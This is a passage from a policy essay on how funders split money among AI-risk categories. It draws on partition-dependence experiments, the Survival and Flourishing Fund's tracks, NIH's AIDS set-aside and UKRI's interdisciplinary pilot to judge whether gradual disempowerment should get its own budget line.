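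One objection is that the ranges carry information. Someone who offers four ranges above 1,000 presumably thinks the society might grow, and respondents could reasonably take that into account. Another experiment by Fox and Clemen, reported by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, makes this explanation less likely. Business students judged where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. Each student used the last digit of their own phone number to determine which set of ranges went with which index, so they could see that the grouping was arbitrary. For the NASDAQ, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when one of the four ranges covered that outcome and 50% when it was split into three of the four. For the Jakarta index, which most of the students knew nothing about, the figures were 25% and 75%, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four ranges would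 give.

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people gave lower and upper limits for each probability, and their answers still depended on the grouping.

Scoring forms have the same weakness. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a 1988 experiment in which business students divided weights among the things they wanted from a job. Job security got a weight of 0.30 as a single item. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of one's own position, the two got 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. A funder that scores proposals on "technical quality" and "social impact" could therefore favour engineers by splitting technical quality into two lines.

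### How grouping changes where money goes

Benartzi and Thaler (2001) found in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* that some savers divide their contributions equally among the funds on offer, however many there are and whatever they contain. In one of their surveys, employees of the University of California, Los Angeles, divided imaginary retirement savings between two funds. Offered a stock fund and a bond fund, they put 54% in stocks on average. Replacing the bond fund with one that was half stocks and half bonds led them to take much more risk. They put 46% in the stock fund, which left 73% of their total savings in stocks.

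Benartzi and Thaler also looked at 170 real retirement plans. The average plan offered 6.8 funds, of which 62% were stock funds, and nearly 62% of the money was in stocks. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because employers may offer more stock funds when their staff want to buy stocks.

An experiment by Langer and Fox, summarised by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, more closely resembles the decision about whether to fold gradual disempowerment into another category. Business students divided retirement savings between two companies, then among the funds each company sold. The three funds held stocks, bonds and real estate. When one company sold only the real estate fund, the median share for real estate was 38%. When that company also sold one of the other funds, the median share for the same real estate fund fell to 20% or 24%, depending on which fund was added.

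Companies seem to do something similar with their own money. Large firms tend to invest too little in their strong divisions and too much in their weak ones. Economists have mostly blamed internal politics, since the head of a weak division has good reason to lobby for more. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that part of the cause is a tendency to divide money equally. They found in company records that firms' allocations leaned towards an equal share for each business unit. When they asked experienced managers to divide money within an imaginary firm, where no one could lobby them, the allocations still changed with the way the firm was organised.

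Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an early version of this research in which executive business students ran a company with three divisions. Home Care had three regional branches, Beauty Care had two and Health Care had one. Students who divided the capital among the three divisions gave Health Care a median of 33%, while those who divided it among the six branches gave it 20%. Both groups had the same information about past results and future prospects.

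Savers have good reason to spread their money to avoid losing it all at once, and managers may feel the same. Most of that motive is absent from an experiment in which participants divided financial aid among new university students by family income. The researchers told them that the income bands were arbitrary and that they could give any band nothing. When five of the six bands covered incomes up to $75,000, those families got 96% of the aid on average. When a single band covered them all, they got 48%. The lowest band got the most in both versions, so participants clearly wanted to help poorer students, but about half the money still depended on how the bands were drawn.

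In *Grouping Promotes Equality*, Colby, DeWitt and Chapman report a related effect from three studies in which people allocated scarce organs for transplant. Their allocations produced more total benefit when they chose among individual patients than when they chose among groups of patients. Anyone who divides a budget among AI risks is also choosing among groups.

Grouping can also affect people's choices when they must pick one option and can't divide the money. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked 299 people online to choose one of six charities for a $10 donation, and some of the choices were for real money. Three charities helped animals and three worked on the environment. All six names were always visible. When each animal charity had its own line and the environmental charities shared one, 85% of people chose an animal charity. When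 the arrangement was reversed, 53% did.

An instinct for equal shares can't explain this, because each person made only one choice. In later experiments, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people took a separate line as a sign of what others usually choose. That makes the bias look more reasonable, since a committee could fairly infer from a new budget line that its board thinks the subject is important. But if the board created the line to make the budget easier to read, the committee would be inferring a judgment that the board didn't mean to express.

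### Whether grantmakers would do the same

Researchers have found partition dependence in many settings, but Craig Fox co-wrote most of the studies above, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies by separate teams would. The experiments on fault trees, retirement plans, organ allocation and job security involved other researchers. These experiments don't all test exactly the same thing, but their results point in the same direction.

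Knowledge weakens the effect. The NASDAQ answers moved half as much as the Jakarta ones. In *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), the effect was smaller among people with more experience telling the options apart, and among people with stronger preferences. In another experiment, where participants learned how often different shapes appeared on a screen, more practice reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Langer and Fox found no clear benefit from knowledge in their study of savings, but the business students who took part all had similar backgrounds.

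A grantmaker probably knows more about some risks than others. Someone who has funded alignment research for ten years may have a firm view of what another million dollars would do there, but almost no view of what it would do about gradual disempowerment. Misalignment is familiar to her, like the NASDAQ, while gradual disempowerment is unfamiliar, like the Jakarta index. Grouping may therefore influence her most on gradual disempowerment, the problem whose grouping the funder is thinking of changing.

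Practice won't help the grantmaker much either. The people who watched shapes on a screen could see how often each one appeared, but nobody can show her how often a society loses influence over its government to AI.

Motivation and workload probably matter too. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, conglomerates whose managers owned more of the company were less inclined to spread spending evenly among divisions. They also describe an experiment in which people requested shares of a common pool of resources. Those trying to remember a long string of numbers made requests closer to an equal share than those with nothing to remember. Most grantmakers care about their work but have no financial stake in the results, and many are busy.

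There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the experiments. The executive students had a short description of an imaginary firm, while a grantmaker can read full proposals, talk to the applicants and change her mind next year. She may also never have to divide a fixed sum among headings, which is the task that produces the bias. A funder can avoid that task by funding whatever clears a general bar, as Coefficient Giving meant to do in its AI governance call. The bias is more likely to appear when a board has an hour at its annual meeting to agree on percentages for four risks.

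Spreading money somewhat evenly is also sensible because returns diminish, and because a funder that is unsure of its estimates has good reason not to follow them too closely. These reasons can justify giving gradual disempowerment more than a rough calculation suggests, but not giving the same work twice as much because it has its own budget line.

None of these experiments tested professional grantmakers. They make it likely that a new category would attract money, but the records of funders that have earmarked money are a better guide to how much.

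### A $100 million example

A hypothetical funder with $100 million to spend judges that misalignment deserves 55% of the money, misuse 20%, power concentration 15% and gradual disempowerment 10%. It could have based these shares on estimates of probability and progress like those in the previous section. But when it sets the budget, it gives 60% weight to these shares and 40% to an equal split among the categories. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of the same form for probability judgements, in which people combine the evidence for an event with a prior belief that all the events are equally likely.

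With four categories, an equal split would give each one $25 million. Gradual disempowerment therefore gets

0.4 × $25 million + 0.6 × $10 million = $16 million

If the funder folds gradual disempowerment into misalignment, there are three categories, and an equal split would give each $33.3 million. The enlarged misalignment category has a judged share of 65%, so it gets

0.4 × $33.3 million + 0.6 × $65 million = $52.3 million

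How much of this reaches gradual disempowerment depends on how the officer divides the money within the category. If she divides it in proportion to the judged shares, gradual disempowerment gets 10/65, or about $8.1 million. If her criteria suit alignment research and only 5% of the money goes to other work, gradual disempowerment gets $2.6 million.

| $ million | Judged share | Separate | Folded in, divided in proportion | Folded in, only 5% passes |
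|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 55 | 43 | 44.3 | 49.7 |
| Misuse | 20 | 22 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Power concentration | 15 | 19 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10 | 16 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

If the officer would have divided the money in proportion, a separate category gives gradual disempowerment about $8 million more. Most of this comes from misuse and power concentration, which lose $3.3 million each because an equal split among four categories gives them less than an equal split among three. Misalignment, which used to include the work on gradual disempowerment, loses only $1.3 million. The officers for misuse and power concentration may not expect a change to the misalignment budget to affect them.

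If only 5% would have passed, separation moves $13.4 million, half of it from misalignment. The misalignment officer therefore has a selfish reason to want gradual disempowerment in her category and then to reject most of the proposals. She could do this without being cynical, just by believing that her own field is more important and applying her existing criteria.

The same bias can lead a funder to give a problem too little money as part of a broader category and too much as a separate one. The funder judges that gradual disempowerment should get $10 million. It gets $6 million too much as a separate category, and either $2 million or $7.4 million too little as part of a broader one.

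Separation doesn't make the budget as a whole much more accurate either. Compared with the judged shares, $12 million is misallocated with four categories and $12.7 million with three, however the misalignment officer divides her money. Grouping mostly changes which problems get too much or too little. The harm may still differ, because a small field that loses $7 million of a $10 million budget may lose most of its researchers, while a large one could absorb the same cut.

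The 40% weight is a guess, but the experiments give some idea of what is plausible. In this model, the weight is the change in people's answers divided by the change in the equal share. The decision analysts' answer rose by 15 percentage points when the equal share rose by 60, which implies a weight of 25%. The NASDAQ answers imply 50%, and the executive students' answers about 80%. These figures are rough because they treat a group's median as one person's answer. The model also fails for the student aid experiment, where it would require participants to think poorer families deserved more than 100% of the money.

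| Weight on an equal split | Separate ($ million) | Folded in, divided in proportion ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 25% (as for the decision analysts) | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 16 | 8.1 |
| 50% (as for the NASDAQ) | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| 80% (as for the executive students) | 22 | 6.1 |

Creating the category would lead a funder as careful as the decision analysts to move about $5 million, and a funder like the executive students to move about $16 million. If the weight is zero, the grouping has no effect, as long as the misalignment officer divides her money in proportion.

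The effect also depends on which category absorbs the problem. If the funder folds gradual disempowerment into power concentration instead, the combined category has a judged share of 25% and gets $28.3 million. Divided in proportion, that gives gradual disempowerment $11.3 million, which is more than its judged share. An equal split moves money from categories that deserve more than an equal share to those that deserve less, and a problem folded into a category gains or loses with it. Gradual disempowerment would lose the most if it were folded into misalignment.

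Other officers can also increase their funding by splitting a category. If the misalignment officer responds to the new category by splitting her own into "deception" and "control", there are five categories, and her two together get $49 million instead of $43 million. Gradual disempowerment falls from $16 million to $14 million, even though no one has changed their view of any risk.

So far the judged shares have stayed fixed, but the experiments on probability suggest that they would change too. If the funder asked its advisers to divide 100 points among four named risks, their 10% for gradual disempowerment may already be biased towards an even split of 25% each. If the even split had the decision analysts' weight of 25%, the advisers' underlying judgement would be only 5%, because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. The funder would then apply the bias a second time when it set the budget,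 and would spend $16 million on a problem that its advisers, without the list, thought deserved $5 million.

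## What happened when funders set money apart

Two funders have tried something close to a separate category. Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given two subjects their own evaluators. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, reserved about a tenth of its budget for HIV/AIDS from the early 1990s until 2015. Neither was addressing gradual disempowerment, so both cases are analogies. The fund's evaluators can recommend money for any eligible project, while NIH promised a share to one disease in advance.

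### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

The money in these rounds comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund advises him through its S-Process, short for "simulation process". An applicant first needs a speculation grant, which is a quick grant from someone Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. This grant guarantees the application a place in the round. Evaluators must at least skim every application with a guaranteed place, but they choose which ones to study closely.

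Each evaluator then estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. She might think, for example, that a small institute would use its first $200,000 very well, the next $200,000 fairly well and anything beyond that badly. Tallinn similarly estimates how useful it is to let each evaluator direct another dollar. Software uses both sets of estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The total for a group of evaluators therefore depends on his opinion of them as well as their opinion of the applicants.

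The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Suppose three evaluators score a study of voters and AI at 9, 2 and 2, and an alignment project at 5, 5 and 5. Averaging the scores would favour the alignment project, but the S-Process would tend to favour the voter study. An unusual proposal can therefore get money without its own category, as long as the fund has recruited an evaluator who likes it.

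The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave its Freedom and Fairness tracks their own evaluators so that neither value would depend on bipartisan agreement, but it didn't intend the tracks as general support for left-wing or right-wing politics. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), the Freedom track covers free speech, liberties such as privacy and private property, and the ability of separate territories to regulate technology in their own ways. The Fairness track covers monopolies in AI, unfair discrimination, and giving more of the world's people a say in AI and a share of its benefits.

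Some work on gradual disempowerment would fit under either heading. But neither list includes people losing influence when nobody is taking it from them, and both tracks are closer to a power concentration category. The fund did expect the tracks to widen what it supported. It told the people who make speculation grants that proposals it might not have backed in earlier years now had a chance.

### What the evaluators recommended

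The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the results for the tracks' first year. The table compares them with the 2025 results, in millions of dollars. The last row shows results for a simulated evaluator whose views are the average of everyone else's.

| Evaluators | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
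| Main (six people) | 3 to 10 | 11.78 | 6 to 12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom (three people) | 1 to 3 | 3.29 | 2 to 4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness (three people) | 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2 to 4 | 1.80 |
| Simulated average | none | 1.69 | none | 3.58 |

In 2025, the Freedom evaluators recommended three and a half times as much funding as the top of their estimated range, and almost as much as the six Main evaluators. The Fairness evaluators recommended less than the bottom of their range.

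The Survival and Flourishing Fund has often exceeded its estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that five of the nine rounds before the tracks existed did so, including one in 2023 that distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. The gap between the two new tracks is more surprising, because they had the same number of evaluators and the same estimate, yet the Freedom total was almost eight times the Fairness total. The laboratory evidence on grouping would suggest a more even result, but nobody in the S-Process has to divide a fixed sum among headings.

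Individual grants differed even more, as these 2025 recommendations show, in thousands of dollars.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Research | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Forethought | 66 | 6 | 17 | 14 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 |

ACS Research, where Jan Kulveit works, led *Gradual Disempowerment*. Three evaluators on the Freedom track recommended a grant for the group, but they recommended more than twice as much for MIRI, which is known for its work on misalignment. The ACS grant alone is therefore weak evidence that the track rescued a neglected subject.

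Neither organisation was guaranteed its full grant. Tallinn had pledged $1.50 for each dollar ACS raised from other donors by the end of 2025, so ACS had to raise $204,000 to collect $306,000 of its grant. MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 to collect another $1,392,000 from him. Both grants were for general support, so their size doesn't show how much work on gradual disempowerment they funded.

### Whether the evaluators or the labels moved the money

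One reading of these results is that a track's label matters much less than its evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's report that evaluators "crossed track boundaries substantially" in 2025 supports this. Applicants could flag their proposals for Freedom, Fairness, both or neither. Proposals flagged for Freedom, including those flagged for both, got $11.82 million from all evaluators combined. The Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to proposals not flagged for Freedom.

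Forethought's grant supports the same conclusion. Forethought studies AI-enabled coups, a topic closer to the Freedom track's stated aims than MIRI's research, and the Freedom evaluators recommended $6,000 for it. Forethought may have needed little money, but the Freedom label didn't guarantee it a large grant.

The Fairness evaluators recommended nothing for ACS, even though they included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose own account of AI catastrophe is gradual. They may still have thought well of the group. If the evaluators agreed that ACS could use no more than $700,000 well, the others had good reason to spend their money elsewhere once the Freedom evaluators had covered $689,000. But the published figures would look much the same if the Main and Fairness evaluators had thought ACS worthless, so a funder deciding whether it needs a separate category can't tell from them who would have funded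 ACS otherwise.

Recusal could also explain MIRI's figures, since two of the six Main evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may not have judged it. However, the Main evaluators also recommended nothing for MIRI in 2024, when the fund named neither man as an evaluator.

The comparison with 2024 counts more against the idea that evaluators explain everything. The Freedom track kept its label and at least two of its three evaluators, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, yet its total more than quadrupled, while the total for the whole round rose by about 80%. In 2024 the Freedom evaluators recommended $12,000 for ACS and $54,000 for MIRI.

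ACS's grant may have grown because *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in early 2025 and persuaded the evaluators, but that wouldn't explain why MIRI's grant grew even faster. Matching pledges were also new in 2025, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the process. But pledges could make up at most about $5.6 million of the Freedom recommendations on the published list, and the track's total rose by $10.7 million. Tallinn may also have decided to trust these evaluators with more money, or the third evaluator, who is anonymous, may have changed, but the announcements don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

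So the label had little direct effect on which organisations got money, and the choice of evaluators mattered more. The amount they could direct probably depended on Tallinn. The label still had an indirect effect, because the fund created a track and then recruited Watson, Mowshowitz and their colleague to fill it.

### The fund's 2026 rounds

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks and added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It hoped the theme rounds would support projects that earlier rounds had passed over. It expected to announce the track results in September 2026 and the theme round results by the end of November.

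The theme rounds have much firmer boundaries than the tracks. Only a theme's own evaluators review its applications, and an organisation needs a distinct project for each round it enters. A strong climate proposal can therefore no longer win over a sympathetic evaluator from another round, but it also won't have to compete with AI projects for a busy evaluator's attention. Once both sets of results are out, they will allow a rough comparison of firm and loose boundaries at the same funder, although the subjects differ too.

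The empowerment theme is less closely related to gradual disempowerment than its name suggests. It funds research on enhancing people's bodies and minds, partly so that they can keep pace with AI economically. This could help people stay useful to employers and governments, but the theme would not fund the two political economists' study.

The fund estimates $2 million to $4 million for each of the three themes, and the same for Freedom and for Fairness. Five subjects this different are unlikely to deserve equal sums, and the estimate for Freedom is unchanged even though its evaluators recommended $13.99 million the previous year. The fund seems to be dividing money evenly among headings out of habit, though this does little harm while it is willing to ignore its own estimates.

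### A tenth of the budget for AIDS research

NIH had much less freedom to depart from its figure. In the early 1990s, Congress and NIH informally agreed that AIDS research should grow in step with NIH's whole budget. At the time, patients typically survived less than a year after an AIDS diagnosis, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. A 1991 Institute of Medicine report put the AIDS share of NIH's budget at 9.7%, so the agreement largely preserved the existing share.

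A 1993 law added another kind of protection by creating a separate budget for AIDS research within NIH. The informal agreement, rather than the law, set the size of that budget at a tenth of NIH's money, which came to $3 billion a year by 2015.

NIH divided this money among its institutes, each of which had to spend its AIDS allocation every year. Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* reports that this led some institutes to stretch the definition of AIDS research and others to relax their quality standards. Dividing the money was part of the problem, because an institute that specialised in hearts or eyes had to find AIDS projects to fund even if the best AIDS proposals that year were about vaccines.

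The evidence on quality is disputed. At a 2015 Senate hearing, Senator Bill Cassidy said that the heart institute had approved 42% of AIDS applications and 18% of others, and concluded that lower-quality AIDS projects could get funded. Treatment Action Group (2015), an advocacy organisation, replied that the AIDS programme received fewer applications. That explains the difference in approval rates, but it doesn't rule out a lower standard. If the AIDS applications were as good as the others on average, funding the best 42% of them would mean accepting weaker projects than funding the best 18% of the others. The standard would be equal only if the AIDS applications were better on average, and neither side gave evidence on that.

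### What the 2015 review found

By 2015 the original reason for the share had weakened. NIH director Francis Collins wrote in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015) that people with HIV could have an almost normal life expectancy if they started treatment promptly and continued it for life. Critics complained that AIDS got more of the money than diseases that harmed more Americans, such as heart disease, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015). Congress had already stopped telling NIH to keep the 10% share. In December 2015 Collins told his advisers that the argument for keeping it was "not a defensible one", and NIH dropped the share.

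Meanwhile, NIH had started to check what the AIDS money was paying for. It wrote new guidelines and applied them to grants due for renewal. Eisinger (2015), in *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, lists work that would no longer qualify, including studies of tuberculosis or malaria that don't involve HIV, genetic research with little relevance to HIV, and studies of drug use that mention HIV only as one of many possible harms.

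The review put 242 of 832 outside grants (29%) in this low-priority group, although Science gives the share as about 20%. These grants accounted for a smaller share of the money under review, 16% or $65 million, which implies an average of about $270,000 each, compared with roughly $580,000 for the rest. Of the 56 projects that NIH ran itself, 26 were low priority, and they cost $6.6 million.

Eisinger explains that the guidelines measured a project's claim to AIDS money, not its scientific merit, and that a low-priority project could still compete for NIH's other funds. The numbers therefore don't mean that a quarter of AIDS research was wasted. NIH had also only just written the guidelines, so some grants may have fitted the older definition. The review covered only one year's renewals, and the share could have been different among newer grants.

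Often NIH staff, rather than the scientists, stretched the definition. According to Science, some scientists didn't know that AIDS money was paying for their work. For example, an institute might fund a study of the immune system and record it under AIDS because it had an AIDS allocation to use up. The staff who spent the money had at least as much reason to relabel work as applicants did, and they could do it without any change to the proposal. Funders that worry about relabelling tend to think of applicants who add a fashionable phrase to their proposals.

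### After the set-aside ended

AIDS research kept its separate budget after the 10% share ended, because the 1993 law remained in force. NIH put the $65 million into a common pool, and all its institutes could compete for it by proposing high-priority AIDS projects. The minutes of NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2015) add that the Office of AIDS Research could move up to 3% of the AIDS money between institutes, and that its staff would check later in the year whether new projects qualified as AIDS research. So AIDS research also kept its own priorities and reviewers, but it lost its guarantee of growth.

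The effect appeared in the next budget. NIAID (2016), the institute that receives most of the AIDS money, reported that NIH's total had risen by 6.6% to $32.2 billion. AIDS research got $3.0 billion, the same as the year before, according to NIH, so its share fell from about 9.9% to 9.3%. A full tenth would have been $3.22 billion, so the lost guarantee was worth about $220 million that year, or 7% of the AIDS budget. This is a rough estimate, since Congress might have broken the informal agreement anyway.

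Advocates had tried to prevent it. NMAC (2016), an HIV organisation, published a letter asking President Obama for the $100 million increase that his administration had proposed a year earlier. In the same budget, Congress earmarked $100 million for research on drug-resistant infections, so it was not against reserving money in general.

Spending within the AIDS budget changed more than the total did. Between the 2015 and 2016 budgets, NIH raised spending on finding a cure from $161 million to $231 million and cut spending on the next generation of HIV drugs from $587 million to $478 million. Some of this may be relabelling, because NIH had only recently begun to count research on a cure separately. Still, a funder can apparently redirect a good deal of money within a category without increasing the category's total.

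### Protection, relabelling and rigidity compared

NIH gave AIDS researchers a sum they could count on for about 25 years. Steady funding matters for slow work, such as a ten-year study of how often officials overrule their AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has never offered this, and its grants can change sharply from one year to the next. Its evaluators recommended $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, although the fund's total had grown. ACS has benefited from this volatility but could lose funding next time.

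However, a funder can still cut money it has protected for years. Despite the separate AIDS budget, the Trump administration decided in 2025 to end the largest NIH programme for HIV vaccine research, as WBHM's *A promising new HIV vaccine was set to start trials* reports. One researcher's work in the programme depended on a seven-year grant of $258 million.

Relabelling caused trouble at NIH because the AIDS label gave access to money. At the fund, a label gives access to very little, since every evaluator can read every eligible application. Proposals flagged for both Freedom and Fairness got $10.71 million in 2025, compared with $1.11 million for those flagged for Freedom alone. Many applicants presumably ticked both boxes because doing so had no downside. The Meaning Alignment Institute got $145,000 from the Freedom evaluators in 2024. In 2025 it got $33,000 from them and $116,000 from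 the Fairness evaluators, so its total barely changed.

Closer checking reduces relabelling but doesn't remove the incentive for it. According to Eisinger, NIH's 2015 rules for projects only partly about AIDS charged the AIDS budget nothing if AIDS made up less than 10% of the project, a quarter of the cost if it made up 10% to 25%, and half if it made up 26% to 50%. A $1 million project would therefore take $250,000 from the AIDS budget if it was 25% about AIDS, and $500,000 if it was 26%. An institute that wanted to save its other money had a reason to rate such a project at 26% instead of 25%. A funder that used similarly broad bands to split grants between misalignment and gradual disempowerment would create a similar incentive.

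Rigidity was also mostly a problem at NIH. The institutes had to spend their full AIDS allocations, while the fund's Fairness evaluators could stop $200,000 short of their minimum without looking for weaker projects. A firm maximum would have affected the fund far more than a firm minimum, because it would have blocked about $10 million of the Freedom recommendations. Nobody has compared those recommendations with what other evaluators would have done with the money, so it is unclear whether blocking them would have been a loss.

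A fixed share is also easy to attack. Cassidy told the Senate hearing that one trial of heart disease in people with HIV took 21% of the heart institute's budget. Treatment Action Group put the figure at 0.14%, and thought he had divided the trial's multi-year cost by one year's budget for the institute's small AIDS programme. A small budget line for gradual disempowerment would be open to the same mistake, because a single large grant could appear to use up the whole category's budget.

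Special treatment tends to outlast its purpose. NIH created separate application dates for AIDS research to speed up funding early in the epidemic. It will not drop them until its advisory councils' January 2027 reviews, according to UCSF's *NIH Removes AIDS-Specific Application Due Dates*. NIH could see from death rates and life expectancy that the disease had changed. A funder that reserved a share of its budget for gradual disempowerment would have no comparable figure for judging whether the share had become too large or too small.

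## Choosing the form of the category and checking whether it works

A guaranteed share of the budget, like the one AIDS research had, is only one form a category can take, and probably the hardest to undo. The right form depends on why good work on gradual disempowerment isn't funded. Applicants may not know the subject is welcome because it isn't listed, the selection criteria may favor other work, the money may run out before this work is funded, or nobody may be applying.

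| Option | Cause of neglect it addresses | Main cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the budget as it is | None | Any neglect continues | Small donors, and funders whose files show no problem |
| Tag grants across existing categories | No label, but only inside the organisation | A few weeks of staff time a year | Government programmes, large foundations |
| Add evaluators who share the common pot | Wrong criteria | Fees, training and longer discussions | Pooled funds, large foundations |
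| Open a small exploratory fund with an end date | No label, no applicants, and some lack of money | A few million dollars and a specialist's time | Large foundations |
| Create a permanent set-aside | No money | Freedom to move money later | Large foundations and government programmes that already get many strong proposals |
| Create a wider structural-risk category | No label, for several subjects at once | Vague boundaries and difficult comparisons | Large foundations and government programmes with few proposals on each subject |

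Someone who gives away $20,000 a year has little use for budget categories, but she has to decide whether to pick a project herself or give to a pooled fund. EA Funds, which runs such a fund and so has an interest in the argument, argues that individual donors mostly hear about organisations that are easy to find, which tend to need the money least. The point is plausible, but its fund covers much more than gradual disempowerment, so a donor who cares mainly about this problem may prefer to pay for one small study.

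Tagging takes little staff time. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 400 grants, the work takes about 133 hours a year in total. Tagging suits a government programme that can't easily move money between budget lines, because it doesn't require moving any. But it doesn't help applicants the funder has already turned down.

New evaluators can help that applicant, and a British scheme suggests how. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, consists of councils that each cover a group of disciplines. Normally, at least 51% of an interdisciplinary application must fall within one council's area. According to UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026), some good proposals can't meet that rule, and others fail because reviewers judge them only by the standards of their own disciplines. In 2023 UKRI launched a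 £65 million pilot for such work. It defined good interdisciplinary research, trained a pool of assessors to apply the definition, and had them discuss their scores, because assessors tend to disagree more than usual about this kind of work.

The pilot funded 68 projects, and comments from the councils suggest that several would have failed in the ordinary competitions. An application's odds of being novel were about 1.5 times those of comparison projects in the first round and 2.3 times in the second. But novel projects aren't always good, and UKRI helped evaluate its own scheme. The pilot also introduced new assessors and a reserved budget at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more. UKRI has since ended the scheme. Its staff write in the foreword to the full report (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) that some of the scheme's methods are already entering UKRI's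 general policies, and that a working group will recommend how to spread the rest.

Foundations have more experience with small exploratory funds. In *Special grantmaking* (La Rocque and Kibbe, 2020), two staff members of the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation describe money that foundations keep for work outside their main programmes. They recommend a fixed annual sum, written selection criteria, and public information about what the fund supports, because otherwise the money tends to go to people who already know the chief executive. They draw on their own experience and know of no accepted best practice for staffing such funds.

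The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, has run two explorations of this kind. In 2018 it allocated $10 million over two years to look for alternatives to free-market orthodoxy. Under the plan in its board memo, which the Global Solutions Initiative republished, staff would identify grantees and co-funders, test whether the work was feasible, and ask for more money only if the results justified it. Staff judged that they did. Hewlett's *Economy and Society Initiative Grantmaking Strategy* (2020) reports strong interest among academics, think tanks and other funders, and describes the five-year, $50 million programme that followed. An earlier exploration of political polarisation also grew, from $15 million a year to a proposed $20 million.

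Two cases don't prove that exploratory funds always expand, but the staff who ran these funds also wrote the proposals to continue them. Researchers' interest is also weak evidence of quality, because they seldom object to new money for their subject. An end date is therefore useful only if the funder also decides beforehand what would make it stop funding.

A wider structural-risk category makes sense when each subject within it is too small to justify its own staff. A funder that gets four good proposals a year on gradual disempowerment and twelve on structural risks of all kinds could employ one officer for the twelve. The officer would still need outside advice, because few people can judge proposals on both tax politics and submarine detection.

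### Which change to try first

A funder should start with the cheapest change that could fix the problem its audit found. Suppose the audit turns up 14 declined proposals on gradual disempowerment, eight of which the officers rejected for lack of fit. The funder could ask two political scientists to score those eight together with eight grants it funded, without telling them which are which. If several rejected proposals score higher than the funded ones, the funder needs different evaluators or criteria, which it can change without adding a budget line. If the rejected proposals all score badly, the officers probably cited lack of fit to avoid saying the work was weak.

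If there are few proposals of any kind, the funder first needs to know whether researchers have ideas they aren't submitting. One applicant to the British pilot had been planning a project for about five years without submitting it, because it "didn't fit anywhere". A call for proposals is a cheap way to find such people, and it doesn't require the funder to reserve any money.

If the call brings in few projects, the funder can pay people to create some. EA Funds thinks the AI field has many programmes for training people but far fewer for starting new organisations. It says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. For that sum, an economist and a political scientist could spend a summer designing a study of how officials lose the ability to work without AI. Some designs will turn out badly, and the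 funder should expect to drop them.

Reserving money is worth considering only if good proposals still go unfunded after these changes. Officers may have committed their budgets by June, before a strong proposal arrives in October. La Rocque and Kibbe mention funding late proposals as one use for a special fund, but a funder could also tell each officer to hold back a tenth of her money until the autumn. Proposals may also lose to larger categories, if the misalignment officer reads a political scientist's favourable assessment and still prefers another alignment project of lower quality. A set-aside would help in that case, because the obstacle is the officer's control of the money rather than the evaluation.

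The main objection to this order is that it is slow. If each step takes a year, a funder who expects AI to transform the economy soon may not want to wait. But changing the criteria and publishing a call cost so little that the funder can do both at once. It can also open an exploratory fund straight away if its old records are too thin to show what went wrong.

### Signs that the category is failing

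Relabelling is the easiest failure to miss, because it makes a new category look active. A funder should suspect it if most applicants already have grants from that funder for similar work. One test is to delete the phrase "gradual disempowerment" from a proposal and ask a reader what problem the project addresses. If the reader can't tell, the phrase was probably only there to get the money. Researchers often adapt a project to whatever funding exists, so relabelling isn't always dishonest. When UKRI asked 650 applicants what they would have done without its pilot, 41% said they would have reworked the proposal for another of its open competitions and 23% for a different funder, according to the technical annex to the evaluation (UKRI, 2026).

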